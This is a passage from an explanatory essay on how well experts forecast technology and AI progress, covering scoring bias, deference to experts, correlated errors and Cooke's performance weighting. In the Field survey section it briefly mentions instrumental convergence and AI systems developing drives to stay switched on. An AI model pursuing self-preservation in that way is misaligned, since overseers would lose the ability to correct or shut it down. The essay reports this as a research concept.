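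In climate technology, by contrast, both groups forecast too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes a year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Solar power was already a large industry with decades of falling costs when experts underestimated it, but hydrogen and carbon capture were barely past the demonstration stage, so forecasters had to guess how much they would grow and guessed too high.

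Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters again did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The institute notes that many questions favoured such rules because they were about rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

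### Why early scoring favours one side

Many AI forecasts give a date for a milestone, and people usually notice them when the milestone arrives. If a milestone predicted for 2050 arrives early, we know at once that the forecast was too late, but if the forecast is correct or too optimistic, we won't know for decades.

Suppose a researcher considers 100 milestones and gives each of them a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2050. Suppose too that she is perfectly calibrated. In 2026 ten of the milestones have arrived, all 24 years ahead of her median date. Someone who reviews only the settled questions will find ten underestimates of progress and no overestimates, and will give her a Brier score of 0.81. Scoring all 100 on what she said about 2026 gives

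0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09,

the score that a calibrated forecaster should expect at 10%.

This objection applies to the Putnam forecast, because milestones that came early are easy to pick out. It also applies to the Mathematical Olympiad question, where forecasters predicted the year AI would succeed. That forecast could be scored in 2025 only because AI had succeeded. The objection applies partly to the forecast of METR's record. Because a record can only rise, an underestimate can be identified in May, but an overestimate can't be confirmed until December.

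The bias can't explain every underestimate, though. The 2025 survey and Steinhardt's contests asked for values on a fixed date, so the forecasts would be scored however slowly AI progressed, and forecasters still underestimated revenue and progress in mathematics. The tournament's questions on MATH and MMLU also asked for values on a fixed date.

Fixed dates also show when forecasters expected too much. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and by 1985 he was wrong. A forecast for 2050 can't fail in this way for another 24 years. Scoring forecasters fairly at this early stage would therefore mean fixing the dates in advance and counting every question, including those where nothing happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report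 largely drafted by language models, lists the shortage of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### Do specialists beat generalists?

In the evidence so far, specialists have not forecast more accurately overall than skilled generalists. Tetlock asked his experts about countries inside and outside their specialty, and they were about equally accurate on both. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

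Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So knowledge or practice helps a great deal, but specialist knowledge hasn't added much to what a practised forecaster can pick up. Forecasts of COVID-19 showed a similar pattern. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* found that specialists did better than ordinary people, but also notes that a group of practised amateurs on the forecasting site Metaculus appears to have beaten infectious disease modellers on several questions.

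One exception comes from Tetlock's original project, which included forecasts looking up to 25 years ahead. In results he and colleagues published in 2023, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move.

The experts in the tournament also did better than the superforecasters on AI, giving about two and a half times as much probability on average to what happened. But the experts on climate technology did worse than the superforecasters, and in both fields the experts expected more progress. Specialists may simply be more hopeful about their own technology, which would make their forecasts more accurate when it advances quickly and less accurate when it stalls. Four AI benchmarks and two climate technologies are too few to tell whether the AI experts did better for this reason or because they understood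 AI better.

Accuracy on the settled questions is also no guide to which group to believe about extinction. Forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree completely about what those scores will lead to. The institute compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of the long-term risks and found correlations that were all close to zero. Similarly, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later.

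## How much weight should expert opinion get on a speculative question?

How much weight an expert's judgement deserves depends on the question. Specialists have been no better overall than skilled generalists at forecasting new technology, but diagnosing a sick baby takes a specialist. Psychologists have worked out roughly what makes expert judgement more reliable on some questions than on others.

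### When experience teaches

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the signs an expert sees to predict what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The two had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career finding flaws in intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition often worked.

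Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a set of warning signs. Some of these signs were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

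As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Feedback couldn't help him, because what he saw in the tests and interviews had little to do with how an officer later performed. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

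Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because the experts they studied did different kinds of task. Researchers who studied decisions had mostly looked at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found them poor, while those who studied thinking had mostly looked at experts on stable subjects, such as physicists, and found them good. Experts tend to do well when similar problems recur, feedback is available and they can split a problem into parts.

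People can learn to make better judgements about uncertain events if they repeatedly see the results. A poker player never knows the next card, but after thousands of hands she knows which bets tend to pay off. Experts forecasting brain emulation or human-level AI have no such feedback to learn from, because neither technology has been developed yet.

### One forecast in four parts

Even so, an expert may have had practice at some parts of a forecast. Suppose a neuroscientist gives a 20% chance that someone will run an emulation of a human brain by 2100, and reached that figure through the four steps below. The figures are invented.

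| Step | Her probability if the earlier steps succeed | Who has practised judging it |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopes can image every synapse in a preserved human brain | 90% | Neuroscientists, on small pieces of tissue, with results in days |
| Software can trace the wiring from the images | 90% | Neuroscientists, who can check the software against tracing by hand |
| A model built from the wiring behaves as the brain did | 50% | Nobody, for a human brain |
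| Someone pays for the work and finishes it by 2100 | 50% | Nobody |

She deserves a lot of trust on the imaging and the tracing, but almost all the uncertainty in her forecast comes from the other two steps, where her training gives her little advantage. If the imaging and tracing probabilities could each be anywhere from 80% to 100%, her forecast would range only from 16% to 25%. If the other two could each be anywhere from 20% to 80%, it would range from 3% to 52%.

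Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging hard data such as unpaid invoices but bad at judging signs of fraud. Professionals often don't notice when they move from a task they have mastered to one they haven't, and they feel equally confident about both. Anyone who wants to use the neuroscientist's forecast should therefore ask for all four numbers and look elsewhere for help with the last two. People who have planned large research programmes may know more than she does about funding, although they haven't practised forecasting the 2090s either.

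### Choosing between two experts

Now suppose a second neuroscientist gives a 2% chance. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson should choose between rival experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence, which apply to these two as follows:

- **Their arguments.** A layperson can't check the biology, but can see whether the optimist answers the sceptic's objections or avoids them. This is weak evidence, because some people are just better at debating.
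- **The views of other experts.** These don't help much here. In the survey of neuroscientists on preserved brains, answers clustered near 75% and near 10%.
- **Credentials.** Both have doctorates and good publications, which show that they understand brains but not that they can forecast.
- **Interests and biases.** The optimist may work for a preservation company, and the sceptic's laboratory may depend on grants for recording living brains.
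- **Track record.** Neither has one on emulation, but they may have one on the steps towards it. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, and a layperson can look up who had expected it by then.

Goldman argues that track records can help laypeople judge experts because a claim that only a specialist can assess today may become one that anybody can check later, as with an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. The fruit fly is a fair test of judgement about imaging and tracing, but a much weaker test of judgement about whether a model of a human brain would behave like the original. A layperson therefore still can't choose between the two experts on the step where they probably disagree.

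### Who is the relevant expert?

It isn't clear which profession to ask about human-level AI. AI researchers are the obvious choice, but Grace and colleagues stress that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting it. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, and 10.3% about its effects on society. Most were therefore answering a question they hadn't studied closely, though Grace and colleagues cite the same figures as a sign that the survey didn't mainly attract people with an ideological interest in AI's future.

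In the same survey, 55% of the AI researchers asked said that concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether experts were themselves unfamiliar with AI safety research. He asked 111 people with experience of machine learning how well they knew several terms from the field. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well.

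People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The survey gives this idea only modest support:

- About a tenth of the people he emailed replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to.
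- Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, most of them from a fellowship programme on AI safety, and they would be expected both to know the vocabulary and to worry.
- Participants read a short text partway through, in most cases a warning about technology, and hardly changed their minds, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.
- About half agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation, so some people evidently accept the idea without knowing its name.

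Knowledge was also uneven in the other direction, since the most worried participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

Experts' views also seem to depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, about AI that does AI research. Twenty called it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to such systems, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas to overcome.

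Participants offered several explanations. People inside the companies had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. But firm believers also leave universities to join the companies, which have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that raising such scenarios risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These accounts are suggestive but not representative, since the researchers invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations.

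Asking people who study the risk itself introduces self-selection. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, 15 people who study existential risk in general gave the highest median probability of extinction from AI, at 4.75%, compared with 3% from the AI specialists and 2% from specialists in nuclear and biological risks. Their figure may be highest because they know the subject best, or because people who already feared extinction chose to study it. The superforecasters gave a much lower figure and barely changed it after months of argument, which suggests that study alone doesn't produce the higher numbers. A self-selected group may still be right, but its agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had no view when they started.

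### Should an outsider defer?

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who works on biosecurity, argues for deferring in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017). If many people as able and well informed as you have considered a question and your answer is unusual, the fact that it is yours is no evidence that it is right. You may find your argument convincing, but the others feel the same about theirs. Lewis concludes that you should move most of the way towards the group's view, and further still if its members know more than you do.

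If everyone deferred to others, nobody would contribute anything new. Lewis's solution is to keep separate estimates for sharing and for planning. An engineer might estimate from her own analysis that fusion has a 60% chance by 2045, while equally good colleagues average 20%. She can tell them her 60% estimate and make her plans using a figure near 20%.

A harder problem is that AI researchers have no shared view on the chance of extinction to defer to. Their estimates differ so widely that few of them would recognise the average as their own opinion. Modesty still implies that someone with no better information than the group should be about as unsure as the group is, and so should not be nearly certain either way.

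Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) against deferring to experts as a general rule. His test is whether anyone in an institution gains by being right. An amateur can't expect to outguess the price of a large company's shares, because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by trading on it. A central banker gains nothing personally from correcting a bad policy, so the mistake can last. Yudkowsky's example is the Bank of Japan, whose policy he had considered far too tight before the bank changed course. Some economists had said the same, so he was siding with some experts against others.

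One obvious objection is that cranks also believe the institutions are broken. Another is that experts' training gives them a large advantage, which is why philosophers since Goldman have usually advised laypeople to assess the experts and not the issue. For the same reason, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for laypeople to judge the issue themselves. These objections are strong for questions such as whether a microscope can resolve a synapse, but much weaker for whether anyone will fund a brain emulation in the 2090s, where the experts' advantage is small.

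The interviews describe incentives to exaggerate in companies and to sneer in universities, so Yudkowsky's test doesn't settle who is right about AI, but it does help in weighing individual statements. When a company researcher reports a serious obstacle, or an academic expects automated research soon, they are saying something their colleagues don't reward, so the statement deserves extra weight.

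In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that no established field studies when advanced AI will arrive, as climate science does for warming. An outsider therefore has no expert consensus to defer to or contradict. Karnofsky relied on a handful of technical reports, many of them from his own foundation, and estimated a roughly even chance that world-transforming AI would be developed by 2060.

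The lack of an established field of AI forecasting is a good reason not to treat a survey of AI researchers as a scientific consensus, but it doesn't justify trusting whoever has written the longest reports. Karnofsky recognised that danger, which is greater if the writers know and fund one another. His claim that there is no such field is also less true than it was in 2021, because the Forecasting Research Institute, Epoch AI and others now forecast or measure AI progress as their main work. Outsiders can consult them, but too few of their long-range forecasts have reached their target dates to show how far to trust their answers.

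### Are the numbers fit for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using such forecasts at all. They argue that a probability needs a basis, such as an insurer's count of past car accidents or a physicist's calculation of an asteroid's path. Nobody can count past extinctions by AI or derive the chance of one from a tested theory, so forecasters have only personal judgement. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't validate that judgement, because it can't show whether a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government owes people a better justification when it restricts what they may do.

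The best reply is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to give a number. If it does nothing, it acts as though the risk were too small to justify the cost of doing something. Suppose an inspection scheme costs $1 billion and would halve the chance p of a disaster costing $1,000 billion. The scheme is worth its cost if

0.5 × p × 1,000 > 1,

which means that p must be above 0.2%. If the scheme costs $10 billion, p must be above 2%. These figures are invented, but for comparison, the tournament's superforecasters gave AI extinction 0.38% and its AI specialists 3%. With numbers like those, both groups should support the cheap scheme, and they would disagree only about the expensive one.

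So the objection is strongest against costly policies that make sense only if one disputed estimate is right. It matters less for cheap precautions, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help across a wide range of estimates. They are also right about a problem this example doesn't show, which is that extinction has no agreed monetary value. If the assumed loss is large enough, even a tiny and unreliable probability will seem to justify almost anything.

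### What an expert's "no" is worth

In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi asks why anyone should assume that an expert's judgement is evidence at all. In terms of probability, the judgement is evidence only to the extent that the expert would have said something different if the truth were different.

Suppose you give a new technology a 20% chance of success before asking an expert, who then says it won't work. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Suppose experts like her say "no" to 95% of the technologies that go on to fail, but also to 60% of those that succeed. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of success is now

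(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 14%.

The expert's "no" has hardly changed the chance that the technology succeeds, because she says "no" so often. If such experts said "no" to only 10% of the technologies that succeed, that chance would fall to about 3%.

| Share of eventual successes that get a "no" | Chance of success after "no" | Chance of success after "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 67% |
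| 10% | 3% | 82% |

The habitual sceptic's "yes" is far more informative than her "no". She says "yes" about only 5% of failures, so a "yes" from her raises the chance of success from 20% to 67%.

No one knows the true percentages for any group of experts, and we can't estimate them from famous mistakes, because writers collected those cases for being mistakes. The expert's reasons give some indication of which row is closer. If "impossible" means that a law of nature forbids every version, she would rarely say it about something that later worked, so the lower row is closer. If she means that nobody knows how to do it, that was true of most successful technologies at some stage, so the upper row is closer.

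### What a thousand opinions are worth

A large survey looks like much stronger evidence than one expert, but people who share a training may also share its mistakes. Suppose that every expert's error has the same variance and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The average of n such experts is as accurate as the average of

k = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.3, 1,000 experts are worth about 3.3 independent experts, and ten are worth 2.7. The other 990 add almost nothing, and no survey could get above 3.3, however large.

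Drawing experts from different fields helps more than adding experts from the same field. If five experts come from one field and five from another, with correlations of 0.3 within each field and none between them, the ten are worth about 4.5 independent experts, which is more than the thousand from one field. Real fields are never fully independent, so the true gain would be smaller.

A correlation of 0.3 may not be high. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) describes a study in which 20 ice-sheet specialists answered 16 questions whose true answers the researchers could check. For each answer, the researchers recorded how far up the expert's stated range the true value fell. If the errors had been independent, the question would have explained about 5% of the variation in this measure. It explained 55%, so the specialists tended to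 err in the same direction on the same question. By the formula above, the 20 specialists together were worth roughly two independent experts.

Surveys of opinion about the distant future can't reveal this problem, because nobody knows the errors yet. Grace and colleagues point out that their 2023 forecast has a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 one because more people answered, not because they agreed more. The interval describes how precisely the survey measured researchers' average view, and the truth could lie well outside it.

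Goldman makes a related point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, true or false. He argues that their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that this principle isn't true in general. The followers may have chosen their guru carefully, in which case their choice is evidence that he is reliable. In practice, how much weight agreement deserves depends on how people reached it. If a hundred chemists each tried a reaction and saw it fail, their agreement is much stronger evidence than that of a hundred who read the same review article.

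### Weighting experts by test questions

An analyst can test the experts and give more weight to those who do well, instead of counting every opinion equally. The best-known method is the Classical Model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. Each expert first answers about ten test questions on quantities in their own field, whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

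For a well-calibrated expert, the truth should fall in the four resulting intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The method measures how surprising the actual shares s₁, …, s₄ would be if the expert were calibrated. It calculates

2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where n is the number of questions and the pᵢ are the expected shares, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1 with a standard statistical test. Suppose three experts each answer ten questions, with their misses split evenly between too high and too low, and the other answers split evenly around the middle value.

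| True values outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.000005 |

An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, and experts below a chosen cut-off get no weight. Calibration scores vary so much more than the narrowness measure that nobody can make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

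Nane and Cooke examined 49 studies in which 526 experts had made 6,761 such forecasts. When they shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, the best score usually fell, so some experts are better than others. The median calibration score was 0.29 for panels that weighted everyone equally and 0.55 for those that used performance weights with the best cut-off. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the analysts chose the cut-off using the same questions, but Nane and Cooke expect performance to drop only modestly on new ones.

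Weighting experts by their answers to test questions works as long as those questions resemble the one that matters. A neuroscientist can answer test questions about the density of synapses in a mouse's cortex, or the cost of a brain map that is due next year, and her answers would show whether to trust her on imaging and tracing. But no test question resembles the question of whether a model of a human brain would behave like the original, because nobody has answered a question of that kind. Weighting by coherence can't replace test questions here, since it doesn't test her assumptions. For the steps nobody has practised, an analyst has little basis for anything except giving experts roughly equal weight and reporting a wide range of estimates.

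### Room for a mistaken argument

An expert may give a very low probability because she has an argument that the technology can't work. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that such a figure holds only if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X if sound) × P(sound) + P(X if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a physicist calculates that a new fusion design has a 1% chance of working. You think there is a 20% chance that she has made a serious mistake, and without her calculation you would give the design a 30% chance. The overall probability is then 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 7%. The chance of a mistake affects this result far more than her figure does, since the probability would still be 6% if she had calculated zero.

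The correction applies equally to optimistic estimates. If a rival calculation gives the design a 95% chance, the same allowance for error lowers it to 82%.

How large the allowance for error should be is hard to say. Ord and his colleagues use the rate at which journals retract papers as one guide, but only mistakes that somebody catches lead to retractions. Physicists have made large errors even on problems they knew well. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Arguments about machines that nobody has built have been tested less than the designers' reasoning had been, so they need a larger allowance.

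An analyst should discount expert opinion for flawed arguments only once, though. Someone who assumes that experts reject 60% of the technologies that later succeed has already accounted for those arguments, and discounting again would give expert opinion too little weight.
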